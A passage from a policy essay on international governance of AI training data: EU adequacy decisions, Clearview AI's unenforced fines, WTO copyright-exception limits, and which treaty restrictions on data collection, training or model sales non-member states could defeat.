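Smaller states have had to do more than the United States to get the EU's approval for data transfers. Jersey and Guernsey rewrote their data laws in 2018 to match the EU's. South Korea strengthened the independence of its data regulator before the Commission approved the country in 2021, and Japan adopted extra rules for Europeans' data. These approvals cover whole countries or most of their economies. The American one covers only companies that certify their own compliance, because the country's general law would not meet the EU's standard. This carve-out mainly benefits the companies that collect the most data. Size doesn't explain every case, though. In January 2024 the Commission kept Israel's approval despite campaigners' complaints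 about Israeli surveillance.

The facial recognition company Clearview AI shows the limits of rules enforced through market access. It built its database from billions of photographs on the open web, including many of Europeans. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in all. Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable, and could do so because it has no offices or customers in the EU and so had no market access to lose.

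### What a treaty on training data could restrict

Two existing treaties, the Berne Convention on copyright and the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, bear on AI training. They allow copyright exceptions only in "certain special cases" that do not conflict with a work's normal sales or unreasonably harm its author. *Five Problems with Foreign Government AI Copyright Proposals*, by the Copyright Alliance, an American group of rights holders, argues that a general exception for AI training fails this test. Defenders of such an exception would reply that a model's statistical analysis of a book does not compete with the book, a point on which American judges have disagreed.

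Another WTO member could bring a case against Singapore or Japan, but the precedent from a case against a large state is not encouraging. In 2000 a WTO panel found that an American law letting many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying failed the same test. The United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years and has never changed the law. Since December 2019 a losing state has also been able to appeal to a body that has too few judges to hear the case, because the United States has blocked new appointments.

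A new treaty could restrict collecting data, training models on that data, or selling the finished models. For each restriction, different countries outside the treaty would defeat it.

| What members restrict | Small holdout outside | Large outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data from the open web | Defeats it, since one copy can supply everybody | Defeats it |
| Collecting data that a few institutions hold | Little effect unless it holds some | Defeats it if it produces the data itself |
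| Training on the data | Defeats it for smaller models | Defeats it for all models |
| Selling models trained on the data | Little effect, because it has few customers | Weakens it through retaliation, or by living on its home market |

Small states that stay out of the treaty would do little damage to a rule on sales or a rule on data that a few institutions hold, although the sales rule would not cover models whose weights are published. A sales rule would also be nearly useless for keeping laboratory data on dangerous pathogens out of AI models, because a single model trained anywhere is enough to cause harm, and its makers may not want to sell it. Members would do better to restrict access to the data, most of which are not on the open web. They would need the agreement of every country with advanced biology laboratories, but there are far fewer of these than countries that could host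 a web crawler.

If the aim is to pay authors, the total collected matters more than any single violation, and members can collect the money after the training has happened. The minimum tax is therefore a better model for copyright than for a cap on compute. Members could agree on a rate and on who collects first, which would answer CCIA's complaint that separate national claims on the same revenue add up. The easiest version would charge each company only on its sales in each member's market. CCIA opposes India's levy altogether, but says any payments should be based on the Indian market alone. If the United States refused to join, its companies would still owe money on their sales in member countries, though Washington might threaten tariffs, as it did over digital services taxes.
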